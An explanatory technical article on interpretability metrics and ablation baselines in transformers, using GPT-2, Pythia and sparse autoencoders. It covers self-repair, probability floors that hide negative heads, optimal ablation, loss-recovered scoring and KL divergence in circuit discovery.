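A shift from 10 to 8 is much larger than a single head usually causes. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head shortened the residual stream by around 5%. That is a scale ratio of about 1.05, which would add roughly 0.2 to a logit difference of 3.56. But even a small ratio can matter. In their example, a ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2. For comparison, a head's direct effect is often notable once it exceeds 1.

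They also measured the ratio for another last-layer head over a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training text, keeping the 2% of tokens on which the head most directly supported the right answer. Resample ablation shortened the stream on 90.66% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and zero ablation on 100%.

The figure for resample ablation may be surprising, since a replacement of equal length left the stream's length unchanged in the example above. That example assumed that the component was orthogonal to everything else. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head's output often points partly the same way as the rest of the stream, especially when several components predict the same token. Removing it then shortens the stream more than in the example, and an activation from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to point in the direction needed to restore the lost length. Their selection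 of tokens would strengthen this pattern, so we can infer little from the percentages about tokens on which the head has no clear role.

Pythia-160M runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization can respond to a change in a last-layer head. For one such head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive. Zero ablation does not always change the normalization scale more than other ablations do. In GPT-2 small, it changed the scale much more for one last-layer head, but another had similar scale ratios under all three ablations.

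Rushing and Nanda use "self-repair" as the general term for cases where the logit changes by less than the lost direct effect because something later in the model compensates. They estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. This average covers only the top 2% of tokens, and they limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. They present the result as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate. Their discussion also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

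In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later replaced the variable scale in LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalization, with a fixed number. They did this one layer at a time while fine-tuning the model to recover. They then subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and compared the actual change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that held the scale fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimate was wrong by 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was 58% in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place.

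In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear. Subtracting a head's output is zero ablation restricted to its direct path, so the 49% figure does not apply to mean or resample ablation. The figure is also for a single token's logit. For a logit difference, the error from rescaling is proportional to the gap between the two tokens' logits, and it could be smaller or larger relative to the head's contribution.

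Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the length of the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B. They write mainly in directions that barely affect any logit directly, and the rescaling they cause changes how spread out the probabilities are but has little effect on how the tokens are ranked. They are real counterparts of the orthogonal component in the worked example. Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated three of them in GPT-2 medium and found that the loss rose in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm. Measured by logit difference, such a neuron would seem to support the right answer on prompts where the model is right and oppose it where the model is wrong, or the reverse, depending on whether it lengthens or shortens the stream.

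Removing LayerNorm did not make logit difference linear in earlier activations. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients, on 480 indirect-object prompts. For patches to the residual stream, the method's estimates of the normalized logit difference were no more accurate without LayerNorm. This suggests the main errors came from other nonlinear steps between the patch and the output, such as attention and MLPs.

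### When other heads take over

Much self-repair also comes from components that change their output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% compensation from this work, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible.

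Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed this process in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Zeroing the three main name movers, which together contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference, lowered the total only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. These other heads therefore made up slightly more of the loss than the backups did, perhaps partly because heads that had pushed against the correct name did so less.

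To test the role of normalization, Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with every LayerNorm scale fixed at its value from the clean run. They used the change in the whole output distribution to measure how much more ablating a backup head mattered once the name movers were ablated. With the scales fixed, 81% of this increase remained, so rescaling was not its main source. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because name movers have later heads that can take over from them and a last-layer head in Pythia has none.

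Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization scale during an ablation. Freezing makes the last step linear, so a head that only changes the length of the stream no longer appears to raise one name's logit relative to the other's. However, the real model does rescale its logits after an ablation, so the frozen model differs slightly from the model under study. Running the ablation with and without freezing would show how much of the measured drop depends on the rescaling. This would be especially useful for comparing zeros with resampled activations that leave the stream at a different length.

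## Correct-token probability and the limits set by the corrupted run

A logit difference can keep falling however low it already is, but a probability cannot fall below zero. In denoising, where the right answer starts with its probability in the corrupted run, p_corrupt, the effect of a patch is

effect = p_patched − p_corrupt

Since p_patched lies between 0 and 1, the effect lies between −p_corrupt and 1 − p_corrupt. If the corruption leaves Mary with a probability of 0.03, a patch can raise it by up to 0.97 but lower it by at most 0.03.

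The lower limit matters because some components make the correct answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two "negative name movers", heads that lower performance on this task by suppressing the name that ordinary name movers promote. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving such heads out can make an incomplete circuit look complete. For example, if the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 2, the full model reaches 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and no negative heads also reaches 4.

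The two-token model shows how the corrupted run hides these heads. Suppose restoring one head raises the logit difference d by 2 and restoring another lowers it by 2.

| d in the corrupted run | Probability of Mary | Effect of the helpful head | Effect of the harmful head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | +0.381 | −0.381 |
| −2 | 0.119 | +0.381 | −0.101 |
| −4 | 0.018 | +0.101 | −0.016 |

The heads are equally strong in every row, but when the corrupted run strongly favors John, the helpful head appears more than six times as important as the harmful one.

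Noising has the opposite limit because it starts from the clean run. Removing a harmful component can raise the probability by at most 1 − p_clean. If d is 6 in the clean run, Mary has a probability of 0.9975, and mean-ablating a head that subtracts 2 from d adds only 0.002.

This ceiling is the same for every ablation baseline, but it compresses large shifts more than small ones. Suppose the clean d is 0 and the harmful head contributes −2. Mean ablation removes that contribution, which raises the logit difference by 2 and the probability by 0.381. Counterfactual ablation turns the contribution into +2, which raises the logit difference by 4 and the probability by 0.482. The two baselines therefore look much more alike when measured by probability than by logit difference.

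Noising also has a floor, because when the model can't do a task, the correct token's probability is already close to zero and an ablation can barely lower it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed heads in GPT-2 small on two tasks with 200 examples each. On one of them, simple addition, the unablated model got no answers right, and the correct answer's mean log-probability was −7.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0006.

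On the other task, copying a repeated sequence of words, accuracy was 99.5% but the mean log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. Removing a harmful head could therefore raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point but could raise the probability much more. Huang compared accuracy with log-probability and did not test probability itself.

### Two corruptions and two harmful heads

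The main experimental evidence on these limits comes from Zhang and Nanda, who in 2023 described their comparison as the first systematic study of its kind. Earlier, Meng and colleagues had studied factual recall by adding noise to the prompt and measuring probability, while Wang and colleagues had studied the indirect-object task by altering names and measuring logit difference. The two lines of work therefore differed in both corruption and metric.

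Zhang and Nanda tested both corruptions with both metrics and with KL divergence. Their noise corruption adds Gaussian noise, scaled to three times the embeddings' standard deviation, to the embeddings (input vectors) of the key tokens. Token swapping produces a matched prompt with a different answer, as in the pair about Mary and John. Noise doesn't provide a wrong answer to compare with the correct one, so they used the swapped prompt's answer to compute the logit difference for both corruptions.

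For the indirect-object task, they ran GPT-2 small on 500 prompts and corrupted the second "John" by changing it to "Mary" or adding noise. They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In the table, 11.10 means head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero, and a dash marks an undetected head. The negative name movers are 10.7 and 11.10.

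| Head | Swapping, logit difference | Swapping, probability | Swapping, KL | Noise, logit difference | Noise, probability | Noise, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 11.10 | harmful | – | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 0.10 | – | – | – | – | harmful | harmful |
| 3.0 | – | – | – | helpful | helpful | – |
| 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 | helpful | helpful | helpful | helpful | helpful | helpful |
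| 8.10 and 9.9 | helpful | helpful | helpful | helpful | – | – |

Under token swapping, the three metrics agree on every head except 11.10, which probability misses. The average effect in probability was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a head had to score below −0.027, two standard deviations below the average, to count as harmful. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. The correct name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no head could have scored below about −0.03.

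Head 11.10 therefore removed roughly three quarters of the remaining probability but still went undetected. It would have had to remove about nine tenths to pass the threshold.

The detection rule adds to the problem because helpful heads can have large effects, which increase the standard deviation and lower the threshold, while the floor stays at −p_corrupt. If the threshold falls below the floor, no head can count as harmful. Here the threshold and the floor were only about 0.003 apart.

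Under noise, the correct name kept a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and both harmful heads passed the threshold. In the clean run the probability was 0.48, so noising could in principle have raised it by about 0.52. That is far more room to detect a harmful head than either corruption leaves in denoising, although it will vary by prompt.

Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, which further lowered the original answer's probability in the corrupted run, to 0.0005. They now detected neither harmful head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

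Raising the correct token's probability in the corrupted run may not be enough to reveal harmful heads. In another test, they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" unchanged. Logit difference detected both harmful heads under either corruption, but probability detected neither, even under noise. KL divergence, which others have proposed for detecting harmful components, also missed both.

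This change also affected the results for the helpful heads. Corrupting the second "John" had revealed at most one of the three main name movers, head 9.9. Corrupting the first two names revealed all three in five of the six combinations, and only 9.9 in the sixth, which used probability with token swapping. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the choice of token determines which information the patch traces, and they recommend trying several tokens.

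Scoring the metrics by how many known heads they recover favors logit difference, because the label "negative name mover" is based on what a head writes to the names' logits. The argument about the floor doesn't depend on this label, since it follows from the fact that probabilities cannot be negative.

### Where GPT-2 XL seems to recall a fact

In the factual-recall experiment, Zhang and Nanda tested a claim by Meng and colleagues that models retrieve a fact mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in one pair ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in and which city the Kinkakuji Temple is in. At each token position, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and added up the effects over the layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject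 tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swapping | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured by probability under token swapping, the last subject token dominates. Measured by logit difference under noise, the middle tokens matter more.

The effect of the metric also depends on the corruption. Switching from logit difference to probability multiplies the ratio by about 3.5 under swapping but by about 2.3 under noise, so a metric correction measured under one corruption would not apply to the other.

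The flatness of probability near zero may explain part of the gap. From a corrupted d of −4, a patch that adds 4 to d raises the two-token probability by 0.482, while one that adds 1 raises it by 0.029. The first patch has four times the effect of the second in logits and more than sixteen times in probability. If restoring the last subject token already has the larger effect in logits, measuring in probability will exaggerate the difference, and should do so more when the corrupted run's probability is closer to zero. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation.

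We cannot determine from this experiment which of the four ratios is right, because nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL retrieves these facts. Zhang and Nanda did not treat the original claim as ground truth either. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the last subject token again had more weight under probability than under logit difference.

Either noise or swapping can give the sharper peak. Restoring MLPs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL produced a peak two to five times as high under noise as under swapping. In GPT-J on addition and subtraction, the peak was sharper under swapping, by up to a factor of four.

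The arithmetic experiments also show a different problem with a low corrupted probability. An earlier study by Stolfo and colleagues had used a metric that includes the relative change

(p_patched − p_corrupt) / p_corrupt

Under token swapping, p_corrupt was usually tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnified the differences between layers. Dividing by p_corrupt doesn't make harmful components easier to compare with helpful ones, because the relative change cannot fall below −1 but can rise into the hundreds.

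On a task where GPT-2 small must predict a year later than the one given, head 6.1 appeared helpful under noise corruption when measured by the total probability of valid years, but harmful when measured by logit difference. The logit difference was the sum of the later years' logits minus the sum of the earlier years' logits. These sums often have different numbers of terms, so an amount added to every year's logit does not necessarily cancel.

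### Does noise break the model?

Zhang and Nanda recommend against noise where swapping is possible, even if the larger corrupted probability under noise makes harmful heads easier to see. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs it normally handles. They offer three observations from the indirect-object task, and call the evidence tentative.

Noise made head 0.10 look harmful when measured by probability or KL divergence. On clean prompts, this head helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling that the name is a duplicate. Under noise, most of this attention pattern disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embeddings directly.

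On clean prompts, the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. After token swapping, they behave the same way with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, they give 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. This split is weak evidence on its own, because a working model that lacked only the information about which name was repeated might also divide its attention.

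The name movers depend largely on an earlier group of heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Under token swapping, restoring the clean values of these earlier heads brought the normalized logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is the clean run. Under noise, the same restoration brought it only to 0.49. Something else in the noisy run evidently interfered, and Zhang and Nanda speculate that the name movers were receiving other corrupted information.

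The amount of noise also affects p_corrupt, and therefore how easily a harmful head can be detected. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

A noisy run can still produce a confident answer. In an extreme case, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that adding noise to the inputs of a particle-jet classifier, at every scale from 0.05 to 2 times their standard deviation, made the classifier strongly confident in one class. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of the training data, so language models may not behave the same way.

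Zhang and Nanda allow noise when there is no suitable token to swap in. They advise against probability in general because it can miss harmful components, and they prefer logit difference. They tested only denoising, on decoder-only models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the argument for a ceiling in noising rests on the bounds of probability, not on their results.

### Practice since then

Some recent work follows the advice on metrics but not on corruption. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject's embeddings and measured the recovery in logit difference. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, both well above the size limit of the 2023 study. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their MLP "experts".

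Restoring one expert's contribution in Qwen3 raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from the correct answer's logit. The correct answer's probability rose in 67.2% of cases, but it never became the model's top prediction. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with swapped tokens, so their work extends the method to larger models without testing whether the two corruptions agree there.

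*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses noise at three standard deviations. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs varied widely from model to model, so the paper rescales its scores before comparing them. The same noise can evidently leave room for a much larger patching effect in one model than in another.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, swaps words or letters in the prompt and scores recovery in logits, partly because logits have no bounds and vary more smoothly as different parts of the model are patched.

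However, a metric that registers negative effects can be misread, because not every negative effect comes from a harmful component. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*). They replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise and restored one MLP at a time, measuring recovery in logit difference. Every MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 scored between −5% and −20%.

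Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative scores to a mismatch between the restored clean activation and the corrupted activations around it, rather than concluding that these layers suppress French. Measuring probability might have hidden most of these scores if French was already unlikely in the corrupted run, but it would also have hidden real suppression. Ablating the same MLPs in the clean run would help separate the two explanations, since removing a layer that suppresses French should make French more likely.

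## Loss as the measure, and the loss-recovered score for sparse autoencoders

Loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an ablation that makes the model confidently wrong can raise the loss far more than one that makes it uncertain.

Suppose a model must choose between two equally common answers and depends entirely on one component to tell which is right. In the clean run, it gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If an uninformative constant replaces the component's output, the model gives each answer 50%. If a counterfactual activation replaces it, the model gives the wrong answer 99%. Resample ablation has the same effect as the counterfactual activation when the donor prompt has the other answer, but changes nothing when the donor has the same answer. The table gives loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

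| Replacement | Probability of the right answer | Average loss | Rise in loss | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Uninformative constant | 50% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| Resampled activation | 99% or 1% | 2.31 | 2.30 | 4.6 |
| Counterfactual activation | 1% | 4.61 | 4.60 | 9.2 |

The constant and the resampled activation both remove all of the component's information about the prompt, and they lower the average logit difference equally. But resampling raises the loss more than three times as much, because half of the donors support the wrong answer. About 0.7 nats of this 2.3-nat increase comes from the missing information and the other 1.6 from misleading information, but the loss alone doesn't separate the two.

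The loss from guessing uniformly grows with the number of possible answers. It is 0.69 nats for two answers, 1.39 for four and 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. If an ablation adds several nats of loss on a task with two plausible answers, like Mary and John, it probably did more than remove the information about which one is right.

### The least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, proposes a way to separate missing information from misleading information. It starts by asking how well the model could have done a task without a given component. The ablated model should therefore differ from the original only at that component, and the inserted value should not depend on the prompt. Many values meet both conditions, including zeros and the mean. If one of them does more damage than another, missing information can't explain the difference, because neither contains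 any information about the prompt. Li and Janson therefore use the value that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with a inserted, and E is the average over the task's prompts. L is the KL divergence from the clean output, and its average is the "loss gap" of the ablation. The intact model has a loss gap of zero.

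The gap for a* is a lower bound on the gaps for zero, mean and resample ablation. Let g(a) be the gap in average loss when the researcher inserts the same value a on every prompt. The gap for zero ablation is g(0), and the gap for mean ablation is g at the mean activation. Resample ablation inserts a different value each time, but the donor is independent of the prompt, so its gap is the average of g(a) over the donors. Since g(a*) is the smallest value of g, none of these gaps can be lower. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the researcher picks the donor to match the prompt.

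Li and Janson call removing information "deletion" and inserting false information "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat one prompt as if it were another. It can also contradict the information in the intact components, creating combinations of activations that never occurred in training and that later layers may handle badly. All the ablations covered by the proof delete the same information, so any gap beyond the optimal one must come from spoofing.

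Even the optimal gap may include some spoofing, because no constant can represent uncertainty if every possible value of a component conveys something definite about the prompt.

The mean would be the optimal constant if the rest of the network were linear and the loss were a squared distance. Real networks are far from linear, so Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. If the search stops short of the minimum, the measured gap is too large.

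Zero ablation would be reasonable for a model trained with dropout, because dropout trains later layers to treat a zero as a sign that the component is off. But as Li and Janson point out, dropout also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

### Six ablations of the same components

Li and Janson applied six ablations to each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For counterfactual ablation, they created the donor prompt by replacing the names in the original sentence with random other names, so the donor prompt did not specifically support the wrong name in the original. "Counterfactual mean" ablation inserts the average activation over these altered prompts.

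| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal gap was a third of the gap under mean ablation and a ninth of the gap under zero ablation. If the excess is spoofing, most of the damage measured with those two baselines is unrelated to the information the component carries.

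For the median component, the optimal gap was nearly as large as the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap was more than eight times the average optimal gap. A few components with very large counterfactual gaps probably dominate the average.

The baseline also changes which components look important. Optimal ablation produced the ranking most similar to that of counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation the least similar. Li and Janson count this agreement in favour of their method because counterfactual ablation uses a closely matched donor, which should contradict little of what the rest of the model has computed. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already trusts counterfactual ablation on this task.

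How much misleading information an ablation inserts also depends on the prompts. In one test, Li and Janson optimized circuits separately for each ablation. On the indirect-object task, the loss was 1.779 under resample ablation and 0.176 under optimal ablation, about a tenfold difference. On the task of completing a year with a later one, the losses were 0.056 and 0.029, about a twofold difference. The year prompts all share one template, but the indirect-object prompts come from several, so a donor activation for that task may come from a position with a different kind of word.

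### Can a fitted constant help too much?

A constant chosen to lower the loss might also improve the model's predictions in ways unrelated to the ablated component. On the earlier prompt, GPT-2 small gives Mary 49% and John about 1.4%. Suppose a researcher fits the constant to ordinary loss. A constant that adds 2 to both names' logits would raise Mary to about 86% and lower the loss from 0.71 to 0.15. It contains no information about which name is right, but it would make the ablated model look better than the intact one, as if the component had been making predictions worse.

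Fitting to KL divergence avoids this because any departure from the clean output counts as damage. The same change would count as damage of 0.43 rather than as an improvement. With only one component ablated, the best a constant can do is restore the clean model's output.

KL gives less protection when the researcher ablates most of the model to test a circuit. The method then fits a constant vector for each of about 150 components, and together these might partly rebuild what the ablation removed, much as fine-tuning would. Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 connections on the indirect-object task. With these constants, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 4.53 under mean ablation and 4.26 under counterfactual ablation. The optimized circuit's loss was 0.18. The constants therefore seem to help a random circuit, but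 not nearly enough for it to perform the task. Li and Janson cut the fitting from 10,000 batches to 200 for this test, although a smaller check suggested that random circuits wouldn't improve much with more.

The test is less informative about circuits that already contain part of the mechanism. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many unused mechanisms, because they would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over this task when the name movers are removed, so it clearly has some spare capacity.

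In Li and Janson's results for circuits with 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% below the best under counterfactual ablation and 62% below the best under mean ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand also compared much better with optimized circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower there, while under the other ablations, optimized circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson suggest that spoofing made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. That's plausible, but the difference would also narrow if the constants used in optimal ablation partly repaired any reasonable circuit.

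A fitted constant is also optimal only for the metric it was fitted to. The constant with the lowest KL divergence may not cause the smallest drop in logit difference or accuracy. For factual recall, Li and Janson fitted new constants to a loss based on the correct answer's probability. They used these constants instead of noise to corrupt the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, then restored MLP outputs five layers at a time.

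With noise, restoring the MLPs at every subject token recovered up to 33.8% of the lost probability, and restoring them at the last subject token alone recovered 19.3%. With the fitted constants, the figures were 35.2% and 11.1%. The effect of restoring the last token alone therefore fell from 57% to 32% of the effect of restoring all subject tokens. This is further evidence that the apparent importance of the last subject token depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

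Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) independently tested optimal constants in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They fitted the constants to ordinary loss, used them to find circuits, and then judged the circuits by logit difference under counterfactual ablation. Their distance score is 0 if the circuits match the full model at every size. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, while those found with mean and optimal ablation scored 0.29 and 0.30. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do best because they also used it for the evaluation.

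They also used a model trained to implement a known circuit, so they could directly check the connections each method picked out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, optimal ablation scored 0.77, mean ablation 0.78 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. To save computation, they fitted the constants separately from the circuit search, so this wasn't a test of the full method. But the scores provide no evidence that using a constant tuned on loss finds better circuits than using the mean.

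### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

Loss is also a standard measure for sparse autoencoders, and the ablation baseline sets its scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by the matching dictionary vector, then adds the results and a fixed bias to reconstruct the activation. Researchers hope each dictionary vector will correspond to a feature people can understand.

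To find out how much the reconstruction leaves out, researchers insert it into the model in place of the original activation and measure the loss. The usual score is

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with reconstruction) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) takes the score from work by Bricken and colleagues and uses zero ablation for the ablated loss. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros then scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

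Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. If zero ablation gives a loss of 12.0, the score is 8.8/9.0, or 97.8%. If mean ablation is used instead and gives a loss of 7.0, the score is 3.8/4.0, or 95%. The reconstruction is the same, but the unrecovered part has more than doubled, from 2.2% to 5%. The table adds some worse reconstructions.

| Loss with reconstruction | Score with zero ablation (12.0) | Score with mean ablation (7.0) |
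|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 97.8% | 95% |
| 3.4 | 95.6% | 90% |
| 5.0 | 77.8% | 50% |
| 7.0 | 55.6% | 0% |

The last row could be an autoencoder that never uses its dictionary and whose bias equals the mean activation. Its output is the same for every text, yet it scores 56% when zero ablation sets the 0% point. The invented zero-ablated loss of 12.0 nats is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens. If the baseline instead replaced the activation with the constant that minimizes the same loss, no autoencoder with a constant output could score above 0%.

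The endpoint affects comparisons between different places in a model, but not the ranking of autoencoders that replace the same activation in the same model on the same text. For example, zeroing the output of a single MLP might raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.4, because the rest of the residual stream remains. A reconstruction with a loss of 3.2 would then score 50%.

### Training compute as the scale

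Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to the zero-ablation scale because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score well. They suggest measuring the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted. Their autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million dictionary entries, recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

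The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute would raise the loss in the worked example by 0.2. Reconstructions with losses of 3.2 and 3.4 would then correspond to 10% and 1% of the original compute, although their zero-ablation scores differ by only about two percentage points.

The compute scale needs no ablation baseline, but it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for similar models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but most outside researchers have nothing comparable for the models they study. Two models with the same average loss can also fail in different ways. A smaller model may have learned less, while a faulty reconstruction may insert a feature that the original activation didn't contain.

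### What evaluations use now

Zero ablation is still common. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses it to compute loss recovered. Two later papers, *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), do the same.

*Aligned Training* also reports explained variance, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the mean activation, so the paper's two scores have different zero points. An autoencoder that always outputs the mean has an explained variance of zero, but it could recover a large share of the loss, as in the last row of the table.

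*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the added loss directly in nats, without scaling it against an ablation baseline. Across nine models, inserting the reconstruction added between 0.080 nats (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.238 nats (Pythia-6.9B). The paper also tested restoring the activation's first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, after the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the added loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. If zero ablation added 9 nats, as in the worked example, the same improvement would raise the loss-recovered score only from 98.7% to 99.3%.

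Raw nats are still hard to compare across models. The added loss was about 0.08 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, but their clean losses were 3.96 and 2.88. Making up 0.08 nats through further training could take very different amounts of compute for the two models.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder, and loss recovered is one of their eight metrics. Their tests on more than 200 autoencoders support this view. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of detail at once, recovered less loss than two leading alternatives at the same sparsity, but did best on five of the eight metrics over the usual range of sparsity.

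A high score doesn't require a fully trained dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with random baselines that kept either the encoder or the decoder frozen. These baselines did only modestly worse on SAEBench's loss and KL measures. Another baseline, which allowed only small adjustments to the decoder, came close to fully trained standard ReLU autoencoders and sometimes did better.

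## KL divergence counts every change the ablation causes

KL divergence compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary before and after the ablation, whereas loss depends only on the probability of the correct token and logit difference only on two logits. The researcher doesn't have to choose a wrong answer or know the right one. Any change in the probabilities raises the KL divergence, including one that makes the model better at the task.

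In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) chose KL for these reasons when they built ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the average KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

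An early version that maximized logit difference on the indirect-object task gave less stable results. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, sometimes below the full model's and sometimes above it. In later experiments, some small circuits had logit differences above 15. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, so it's a poor description of what the model does.

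Conmy and colleagues also tried penalizing the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's. This was unstable too, because once the circuit overshoots, ACDC discards components it would otherwise keep. Opposite errors on different prompts can also cancel out in a gap between averages, but they can't in an average of KL, because KL is never negative on any prompt.

However, the KL penalty differs between overshooting and undershooting the clean logit difference. If Mary and John are the only tokens and the clean logit difference is 4, a circuit with a difference of 6 has a divergence of 0.020, while one with a difference of 2 has a divergence of 0.073.

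Conmy and colleagues compared the metrics by checking how well ACDC recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With corrupted activations, KL scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on the task of completing a year, while the tasks' own metrics scored 0.59 and 0.46. On a task of completing Python documentation, the scores were nearly equal (0.98 and 0.97). When zeros replaced the corrupted activations, KL's advantage on the indirect-object task fell from 0.28 to 0.09. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built circuits may contain errors, so these scores are only a rough guide.

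### Harmful components can still go missing

Heimersheim and Nanda describe KL as a proposed solution to the problem of negative heads, since a circuit that leaves them out and overshoots the full model no longer gets a better score. But KL measures only the net change in the output. In the earlier example, a circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and no harmful heads had the same logit difference as the full model, so if there are only two tokens, its KL divergence from the full model is exactly zero.

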